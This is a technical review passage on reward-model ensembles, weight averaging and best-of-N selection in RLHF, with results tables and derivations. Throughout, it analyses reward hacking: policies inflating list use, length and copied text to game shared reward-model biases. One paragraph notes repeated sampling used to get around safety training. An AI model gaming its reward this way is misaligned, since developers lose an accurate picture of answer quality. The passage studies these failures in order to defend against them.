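The reward models diverged once they had to choose among many answers. Given 16 Reddit summaries, two of the largest models with the same pretraining picked the same winner 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two with different pretraining. With 64 summaries, a model gave its own winners an average score of 2.88, while models that shared its pretraining gave them 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Reward models with a common pretraining therefore overrate many of the same answers, and varying only the fine-tuning seed can't expose those errors.

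The table gives the share of prompts on which the best-of-N answer, chosen using the 3-billion-parameter reward models, beat the SFT model's answer. A larger T5 reward model judged which answer was better.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
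| Five pretraining seeds, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Different pretraining helped on both tasks. But on dialogue, taking the minimum of the reward models' scores instead of the mean lowered the result by 2.4 points, more than twice the gain from different pretraining. A developer who pretrained five models separately and took the minimum would therefore have done worse on dialogue than one who averaged five fine-tunings of the same pretrained model, which is cheaper.

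PPO moved the policy much further from the SFT model than best-of-N did, and this led to clear reward hacking. On the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, the team lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025. The judge's score then fell from 1.43 to −0.35 for the policy trained on a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.51 to 1.22 with the mean of five pretraining seeds. With the largest reward models, the same change raised the score in every case, so larger reward models also protected against reward hacking.

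The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues checked the largest models with a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles still beat single models for both best-of-N and PPO. However, the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking under PPO than the T5 evaluation did, which suggests that the scores above are somewhat too favorable.

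### Hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the trained policies wrote. They found five changes that the ensemble did nothing to prevent, even with different pretraining:

- On helpful dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether labelers had chosen or rejected them. After PPO against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists.
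- Reddit summaries doubled in length. Labelers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to these.
- The longest passage copied from the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

All members of the ensemble scored these answers highly, as they did answer C. Preference data often contain a weak association between some feature and quality, and all five models learn it. PPO then produces the feature far more often than it occurs in the data. At those frequencies the models have no training data to correct them, and they extrapolate in the same direction. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but understate it far from the training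 data, which is where PPO takes the policy.

The synthetic experiment of Coste and colleagues could not have revealed some of these failures. If its gold model scored lists too highly, a policy that wrote more of them would have counted as an improvement. Flipping labels at random adds noise but no systematic bias toward length or format. Human preferences contain both noise and systematic bias, and only the noise resembles the errors that averaging removes.

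### One formula behind the aggregation rules

The rules for combining scores in the early studies came from intuition and experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula.

They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with the ensemble's scores as a sample of its possible values. An imagined adversary may shift probability toward the low values, but pays a cost of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. The adversary's best move weights each score by $e^{-r_i/\beta}$. The reward that survives this attack is

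$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 10$, the penalty for changing the distribution is large, and answer A keeps a score of 1.29, close to its mean. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary puts 83% of the weight on the one model that gives A a low score, and A's score falls to 0.42. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is −0.84, near the minimum. Answer B stays between 1.18 and 1.20 at all three settings because its five scores are close together. The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ goes to infinity and the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero.

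Expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives the variance penalty:

$$\tilde r = \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta} + \dots$$

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the later terms vanish and the penalty is exact, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Otherwise, the penalty can be badly wrong when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, it lowers answer A's score to −5.65, although no model scored A below −1.0. With an ensemble of five, the variance estimate is also typically off by about 71% of the true value, and reducing that error to 10% would take about 200 models.

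Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient of the PPO objective as $\beta$, so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$. But Coste and colleagues had earlier got good results in PPO runs with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues allow $\beta$ to differ from the KL coefficient and suspect that a tuned $\lambda$ makes up for poorly calibrated variances. The formula clarifies what each rule assumes, but developers can't yet rely on it to set $\lambda$.

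### When pessimism backfires

Coste and colleagues found pessimistic rules safer than the mean, while Eisenstein and colleagues usually found the mean as good or better. The amount of error specific to each reward model may explain the difference. Coste and colleagues used tiny reward models in their main experiments, and a quarter of the labels were wrong in the case where the mean failed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pessimistic rules did slightly better in best-of-N only with small reward models on Reddit summaries. When the reward models are better and make less extreme errors, a single low score is more likely to be a mistake about a good answer, and taking the minimum makes that mistaken score the final one.

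Results under PPO were also mixed. On the dialogue task with the smallest reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the judge's score from 0.04 to 0.24 for fine-tuning ensembles but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for pretraining ensembles.

Another form of caution, penalizing a policy early in training for moving away from its reference model, may increase reward hacking later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy using DPO with three strengths of this penalty. They then trained each version online against an ensemble of three reward models, using accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose with the strength of the earlier penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. They argue that a stronger penalty makes the policy's answers less varied,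 and that the ensemble scores such answers less reliably.

The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. Before online training, the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are. The hacking measure divides the reward by its starting value, and this ratio means little for a score without a natural zero. That division is probably why one curve falls to about minus three million. The experiment concerns caution in training the policy and does not test the minimum or the variance penalty.

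### Errors that the members share

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why adding members stops helping. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the mean of reward models drawn independently from a training process. If the process is unbiased, meaning its average score for every answer equals the true reward, then a policy optimized on the ensemble approaches the quality of one optimized on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of members, so quadrupling $n$ halves it. If the process is biased, the policy converges just as reliably to the one that is optimal for the biased average.

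The second case describes the lists and the long summaries. Retraining with new seeds repeats the same process, so it removes the errors that differ between seeds but leaves the bias. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate is also only a bound, and its constant can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so it doesn't guarantee that five models will be enough under strong optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple ran no ensemble experiments.

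Afrin and Shihab put a number on the overlap. Suppose each of $n$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their mean is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\Big)$$

which equals the variance for $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. When Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models against a held-out judge, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

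Disagreement among the reward models measures only the error they don't share. If every model overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores stay as close together as before. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can recover the shared error. The five scores of 2.0 for answer C could mean that C deserves 2.0, or that it deserves 0 and every model overrates it by 2. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

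The ensemble's remaining error matters more as developers sample more answers. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, and the ensemble's errors don't have heavy tails, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most about $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ bounds how widely the errors vary. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises this bound by 41%, and halving $v$ would cancel the increase. If most of $v$ comes from error that the members share, adding more members from the same process can't halve it.

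In a small test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. On the 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Ensembles of five were on average 2.8 percentage points more accurate than single models, and they inflated the chosen answer's score much less. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the minimum or penalizing variance, reliably beat the average. The model that wrote the answers was correct on only about 3% of attempts, so choosing a correct answer was unusually hard.

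### Evidence from outside the ensemble

A second judge may be an unreliable check on an ensemble of reward models. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to rank answers to open-ended prompts in opposite orders. If a developer treats one such judge's scores as the truth, they can't distinguish that judge's mistakes from an error shared by the whole ensemble.

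Expert labels are more trustworthy, but a developer can afford few of them. Spending them on typical answers from the current model may miss the problem, because the answers that a reward model badly overrates can be rare until optimization makes them common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a different way to choose what the experts see:

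1. Optimize a trial policy against the current judge, which may be a reward model or a prompted language model.
2. Sample answers from the trial policy, with extra weight on its less likely ones.
3. Have experts score these answers and use the scores to correct the judge.
4. Train the real policy from the original model against the corrected judge.

In a simplified setting with many kinds of bad answer, where the current model produces one of them with probability $\varepsilon$, finding the judge's errors by labeling typical answers takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ times as many labels as this method. On two tasks, writing clinical notes and a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with typical answers left reward hacking in place, while this method reduced it. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's scores, which Dandapanthula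 and colleagues acknowledge a developer usually can't verify. They studied a single judge, but the same procedure could be used to correct an ensemble's combined score.

### What an ensemble costs

Fine-tuning five copies of an existing reward model takes little compute compared with pretraining one larger model, which is one reason Coste and colleagues give for using ensembles. Pretraining five separate models takes far more. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained checkpoints for others to reuse, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

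Scoring also takes more computation. In PPO, five full reward models must score every new answer, and they occupy memory alongside the policy, the reference model and the value model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests one reward model of 1.3 billion parameters with three scoring heads. The heads add almost no computation, because the network below them processes each answer only once. As measured by a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters, PPO with the three heads overoptimized less than PPO with a single reward model.

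Because the three heads share that network, they read the same internal features, and an error in those features reaches all of them. If reward models fine-tuned with different seeds already share too many errors, the heads probably share more. Hahami and colleagues point to another single-pass option, a Bayesian final layer that outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, but it relies on shared features in the same way. Developers can also average the members' weights into one model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 3, though this discards any measure of disagreement.

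### Relabeling training data with an ensemble

Cohere used an ensemble earlier in the pipeline, to prepare the training data for Command A's reward model. This step ended before policy training began, so the later stages needed only one reward model.

Cohere had found that its reward models memorized preference data, and that their performance collapsed if they saw the same data a second time. It therefore trained in two stages, each on different data:

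1. The first stage used about 4 million samples that Cohere considered lower quality. An ensemble of reward models relabeled them, and the new model trained on them once, with large batches.
2. The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with much smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Some labels came from the strength of human preferences and some from ensembles. Where an ensemble's label conflicted with the human one, Cohere moved the sample to the first stage.

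The labels were soft, meaning that they gave a probability instead of a plain winner. If $p$ is the probability that the first answer is better and $\Delta$ is the difference between the new model's two scores, the loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when the difference between the two answers' scores is $\Delta = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. For a label of 0.8, that difference is 1.4 points. Cohere gave its best-attested preferences a label of 0.999, which corresponds to 6.9 points, and its confirmed ties a label of 0.5, which corresponds to 0. An ordinary preference label is equivalent to $p = 1$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even when labelers barely preferred one answer. Soft labels let an ensemble pass on some of its uncertainty. If its members split over a pair, their average probability is close to 0.5, and the new model learns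 to score the two answers about equally.

The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, and averaged 72.3% on the RMB benchmark. Cohere gives no score for a model trained on the original labels, so how much the relabeling contributed is unknown. Relabeling can also pass on errors that the ensemble's members share. If every member overrates lists, the new labels will favor lists across up to 4 million samples, and the single model trained on them will have no other members to offset its bias. The human labels in the second stage are the main safeguard, but they cover less than a tenth as much data.

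## Averaging the weights of reward models

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. A developer can avoid the extra compute by averaging the models' weights and scoring every answer with the single resulting model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in *WARM* (2024), which stands for weight averaged reward models.

### How WARM works

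The procedure has three steps:

1. *Start from one model.* Every reward model begins as a copy of the same SFT model with the same scoring layer. Ramé and colleagues train that layer on its own first, so that later fine-tuning disturbs the rest of the network less.
2. *Fine-tune the copies differently.* All the copies learn from the same preference pairs, but in different orders and with slightly different learning rates and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). Some copies can also start from earlier checkpoints of the SFT run.
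3. *Average the results.* Each weight in the final model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the $M$ fine-tuned models.

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on a separate set of comparisons, and usually averaged the weights of the best two or six.

The copies have to differ enough to make different mistakes. Averaging checkpoints from a single run worked less well, because late checkpoints were too similar and early ones too inaccurate. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a text classifier rather than a reward model, reports no measurable gain from averaging models that differed only in their random seed. Averages of two models were 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the individual models, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.9.

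### Why averaged weights can stand in for averaged scores

Fix one prompt and one answer, and let $r(\phi)$ be the score that a reward model with weights $\phi$ gives it. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average of the models' weights and $\delta_i = \phi_i - \bar\phi$ the distance of model $i$ from that average. A Taylor expansion around $\bar\phi$ gives the ensemble's mean score:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i r(\phi_i) = r(\bar\phi) + \nabla r(\bar\phi)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \delta_i + \frac{1}{2M}\sum_i \delta_i^{\top} H\, \delta_i + \dots$$

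Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and the averaged model's score differs from the ensemble's mean only by terms of second order and above. If the models' weights are half as far apart, the leading error is a quarter as large.

A tiny network can score an input by multiplying it by $u$ and then by $v$. Two copies with weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) each multiply the input by 0.99, and their average, (1, 1), multiplies it by 1.00. Two copies with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also compute the same function as each other, but their average is (0, 0), which gives every input a score of zero.

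Separately pretrained models may also store the same feature in different units or with opposite signs, so averaging their weights doesn't produce a meaningful model, even if the models agree on every answer. Models with different architectures don't have corresponding weights to average.

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model usually stay close enough for their weights to be averaged. Researchers call this property *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that a model made by interpolating between two models' weights has an accuracy at least as high as the same interpolation between their accuracies. Ramé and colleagues tested this on summaries written by models other than those that produced the training data. Averaging weights and averaging scores gave nearly the same accuracy, and both beat the individual models. The gains were small, with all the accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%.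 *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports that, for value models that steer text generation, merged models likewise achieved almost the same rewards as an ensemble.

Connectivity on one task doesn't guarantee connectivity on another. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged an image reward model with its base model, hoping to restore the visual reasoning that preference training had damaged. Accuracy on human preferences stayed above the straight line between the two models' accuracies, although the unmerged reward model scored highest. Accuracy on visual reasoning fell below the corresponding line. A developer who checks a merged reward model only on preference pairs could miss this kind of damage.

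### Shared features and noisy labels

Averaging the weights of reward models approximates averaging their scores and can save computation. Ramé and colleagues argue that it can also improve the reward, because it filters out what individual models have memorized.

Their argument uses a simplified two-layer model in which each training run either learns a feature or misses it. Suppose only one of six reward models has learned a feature that helps it fit some mislabeled pairs. Averaging the six models' scores reduces that feature's effect to 1/6 of its original size. Averaging their weights reduces the effect by a factor of six in each layer, to $(1/6)^2 = 1/36$. A feature that all six models learned keeps its full effect under both methods. In general, if a run learns a feature with probability $p$, then with many runs, averaging scores multiplies the feature's effect by $p$, and averaging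 weights multiplies it by $p^2$.

To test this, the team flipped 25% of the training labels. Averaged weights reproduced the wrong labels less often than averaged scores did, by several percentage points for some pairs of models. They also did slightly worse on correctly labeled training examples and better on summaries from new sources. The advantage on new summaries matters most for reinforcement learning, but it was small. For the pair of models the team examined most closely, accuracies on those summaries all fell between about 70.8% and 71.6%.

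By the same argument, averaging weights can make a shared bias more influential relative to features that only some of the models learned. If all six models have learned to favor long answers, that bias keeps its full strength, while a useful feature that only four of them learned drops from 0.67 under averaged scores to 0.44 under averaged weights. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a preference for length if every member had one. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a WARM reward model favored a bias in its preference data more consistently than a single reward model did.

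### Results with best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models were very small versions of Google's PaLM, and the preference labels came from a large PaLM model prompted to compare two summaries. Ramé and colleagues measured quality with the same large model as a judge and with a "control" reward model that was larger than the ones under test and pretrained separately.

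The best-of-N experiments with weight averaged reward models (WARM) drew up to 1,000 summaries per post from a T5 policy and up to eight from a PaLM policy. Summaries chosen by WARM beat a randomly drawn summary up to 92.5% of the time. Selecting summaries with the averaged weights of two reward models gave higher control rewards than selecting with either model alone or with the mean of their scores, and averaging the weights of six models did better still. No other selection method won more than half of its comparisons with the six-model weight average.

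The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, which used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. With a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. WARM raised the peak and delayed the collapse. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on the six-model average beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4%. Averaging all ten models delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate.

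These results are weaker evidence against ensembles than against single models. The experiments only tested an ensemble of two models, because larger ones took too much computation, so they did not compare averaging six models' scores with averaging their weights. The two-model weight average clearly beat the two-model ensemble in reinforcement learning, which is surprising because their accuracy was so similar. Weight averaging could have helped by reducing memorization, or reinforcement learning could have magnified small differences between the reward models.

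Another limitation is that the same model labeled the training data and decided the win rates, so it was not a held-out evaluator. The separately pretrained control model is a partial check on this.

### What averaging saves and what it gives up

A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Five of them take 70 gigabytes, while a single model with their averaged weights takes 14. Scoring time falls in the same proportion. Averaging does not reduce the compute needed for training, because the developer still has to fine-tune all five models.

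However, averaging the weights hides disagreement among the members. In the earlier example, an averaged model would give answer A roughly the mean score, 1.36, without showing that one of the five members had scored it −1.0. Without the individual scores, the developer cannot take their minimum or penalize their variance.

Averaging the weights of reward models removes the disagreement between their scores, and how much this loss matters depends on what the disagreement means. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads that share one frozen language model and were trained on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, though some of that may only reflect the arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pessimistic rules often do no better than the plain mean, which weight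 averaging approximates. A developer can also keep the original members and run them on a small sample of the policy's answers. This restores a warning signal with little extra compute but doesn't change the reward during training.

Giving up variety in pretraining is probably the greater loss. The strongest ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments combined models with different pretraining, and a developer can't average the weights of such models. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, also reports gains from averaging the scores of models built on different base models.

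### Later comparisons

Google DeepMind used WARM for Gemma 3 but published no ablation of it. The *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes another use of WARM, a reward model made by averaging the weights of four fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The versions differ in learning rate, schedule and number of passes through the data.

The broadest outside comparison comes from *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a variant of PPO and compared it with existing defenses against reward hacking. The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often the PPO variant beat each defense, so a lower number means a stronger defense.

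| Reward used to train the opposing policy | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| Single model with KL penalty | 59% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| Ensemble, mean | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
| WARM | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

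WARM did better than the single model and the ensemble's mean on all four tasks, but had mixed results against the two pessimistic ensembles. A single reward model with an ordinary KL penalty did about as well as WARM on AlpacaFarm and considerably better on harmless dialogue, so much of the benefit may be available without training extra reward models. The policies were never compared directly with one another, so small differences in the table may not hold in a direct test.

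### UMM-RM

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to get varied members from a single training run by using a mixture-of-experts network. Some layers of this network contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

1. They copy each feed-forward layer of the SFT model into eight experts. One is always active, and the router chooses among the other seven.
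2. They train this network on preference pairs.
3. They merge the eight experts in each layer into one by a weighted average. The always-active expert gets a weight of 0.75. The other seven split the remaining 0.25 in proportions learned from 1,000 preference pairs.

The averaged model has the size and speed of an ordinary reward model. Because all eight experts start as identical copies, their weights have a good chance of staying close enough to each other to be averaged.

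At 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model took about two hours to train, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four for an ensemble of four. It scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as a single model, while the ensemble took 1,544 milliseconds. During PPO, versions of the merged model trained with four or six active experts generally earned higher gold scores than WARM with three members. Fu and Xue show this comparison only as curves and report no win rate against WARM.

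With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the six-expert version beat the mean of four reward models on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. The four-expert version did worse than the same ensemble, winning on 11.8% of prompts and losing on 17.1%. The method is also sensitive to the weight of the always-active expert, and the policy went back to reward hacking when that weight was 0.1 instead of 0.75.

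All of these reward models were weak. On pairs about helpfulness, the single model matched human choices 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the best merged version reached 57.6%. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate. UMM-RM builds an averaged reward model with fewer resources, but it is still unknown whether it helps when the reward models are good.

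### Choosing between one model, an ensemble and an average

A single reward model with a well-tuned KL penalty is the sensible baseline, especially if the developer can use one larger model instead of several small ones, since larger reward models are also harder to hack.

Averaging is attractive when a developer has already trained several reward models to find good settings, because combining them takes almost no extra compute. The result is a single model, which suits online reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every new answer. The developer should first check that the average is at least as accurate as its members on answers unlike the training data. If it is less accurate, the members' weights are too far apart. Pairwise accuracy alone can mislead. The Compass-V2 developers instead judged their candidates mainly by how often best-of-N selection found a correct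 answer to mathematics problems.

An ensemble is worth the extra computation when the developer has reward models from different pretrained families or wants to send disputed answers to human reviewers. The extra computation is also easier to justify when each answer needs scoring only once, as when Cohere relabeled its preference data. A developer can combine the two methods by averaging weights within each family and scores across families. This would keep the differences between families, which matter most, while running only one model per family, but none of these experiments tested it.

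## Choosing the best of N answers

The simplest way to use a reward model, whether a single model, an ensemble or an average, is to choose among finished answers. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers independently from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. It works even with a model available only through an API. Its only setting is N. A larger N makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but it also makes the method more likely to select an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

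### KL divergence and win rate

Give each answer a rank $u$, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, the rank of a single random answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws has a rank below $u$ only if all N answers do, which happens with probability $u^N$. The winner's rank therefore has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Comparing this density with the uniform one gives the KL divergence from the reference model. Averaging $u$ over it gives the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer outscores one new sample:

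$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 u\cdot Nu^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

Each of N+1 random answers is equally likely to be the best, so a single answer beats the other N with probability 1/(N+1). Best-of-N therefore has a win rate of N/(N+1) against a single answer.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate over one sample | Gain from one more answer |
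|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 16.7 points |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 0.33 points |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 0.02 points |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 0.002 points |

Each extra answer takes about as much compute to generate and score as the one before, but raises the win rate by less. Going from 4 answers to 16 raises it by 14 points with 12 more answers, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by about 4 points with 48 more. Answer N+1 adds $1/((N+1)(N+2))$ to the win rate, so doubling a large N cuts the gain from the next answer to about a quarter.

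Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each half the time. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns the better one, and the KL divergence levels off at $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps rising. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in N tries, as with long, open-ended replies. It overestimates the divergence for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", for which Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap at about 20 samples. Papers that use the formula may therefore overstate how far best-of-N has moved a model.

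The win rate is also an upper bound, because ties lower it. A bigger limitation is that it uses the ranker's own scores. Even if a reward model assigned scores at random, its choice among 16 answers would outscore a new sample 94% of the time. An outside judge usually finds a smaller gain. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the best of 64 Reddit summaries won about 85% of the time, not 98.5%. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the chosen answer is. If all of a model's answers are nearly equal in quality, a win rate of 94% may reflect a difference that no user would notice.

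### Coverage

Best-of-N sampling can only return a correct answer if the model samples one. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of N is correct is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 20%, 16 samples include a correct answer 97% of the time. When $p$ is 0.1%, 64 samples include one only 6% of the time, and it takes about 700 samples to have a 50% chance.

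Researchers call this property of the reference model its coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it against a target policy $\pi^*$ that gives the answers a developer would like:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A larger $C$ means worse coverage. Suppose the target policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model does. Every ratio is then $1/p$, so $C$ is 5 when $p$ is 20% and 1,000 when $p$ is 0.1%. Best-of-N needs somewhat more than $C$ samples to compete with the target policy, even with a perfect ranker.

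Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, limits how often selection can succeed, and the ranker determines how close selection comes to that limit. Afrin and Shihab's ensemble picked a correct answer for under a third of the problems that had one among the samples. Poor coverage doesn't show up in a win rate, because even if every answer a model writes is wrong, the best of 64 still beats 98.5% of the model's answers.

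The same arithmetic helps attackers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who samples it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting that answer at least once. Beirami and colleagues cite earlier work that used best-of-N in this way to get around models' safety training.

### When the ranker is imperfect

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for one kind of bad answer, which it scores above everything else. The reference model writes such an answer in one of every 1,000 answers on average, so a test on 100 random answers would miss the problem about nine times in ten.

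Best-of-N returns a bad answer whenever its samples include one, so its win rate on true quality is roughly $0.999^N \times N/(N+1)$. This rises to 94% at N = 32, then falls to 92% at 64, 77% at 256 and 36% at 1,024, which is worse than not selecting at all. The average reward-model score keeps rising as N increases.

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall with a synthetic gold model, but it also occurs on problems with known answers. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three language models, sampling 512 answers from each model to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set. They ranked the answers with a small open reward model called OASST. For all three models, the score of the chosen answer kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer who tracked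 only the score would not have seen the decline.

### Whether another rule could do better

Two papers that Adam Block co-authored reach different conclusions about whether another rule could do better with the same samples and imperfect scores.

Huang and colleagues judge a rule by its regret, the target policy's expected true reward minus the rule's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

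$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is the loss from poor coverage, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from reward hacking. Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model, because the density $Nu^{N-1}$ never exceeds N. The mean squared error on the answers it returns is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$.

With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. The lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, or 0.03 in this example. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N does worse than this limit at every N, so a loose upper bound does not explain the gap.

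Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, gives an answer with score $r$ the weight

$$w = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{r-\theta}{\beta}\Big)$$

The rule sets the threshold $\theta$ so that the weights of the N samples average 1. It then accepts each sample in turn with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. $\beta$ controls how cautious the rule is, and N affects only how closely the result matches the intended distribution. However many answers the developer draws, the probability of a bad answer with a very high score can't rise above a fixed multiple of its original value. With the right $\beta$, the rule reaches the $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ limit, up to a constant. Developers usually don't know $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which they need to find that $\beta$, but the harm from a large N is still bounded.

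Huang and colleagues tested both rules on up to 8,192 answers per prompt from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models they tried, and ARMO-RM is the largest.

| Test and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
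| GSM8K, ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MATH, OASST | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| MATH, ARMO-RM | +21.7 | +26.7 |

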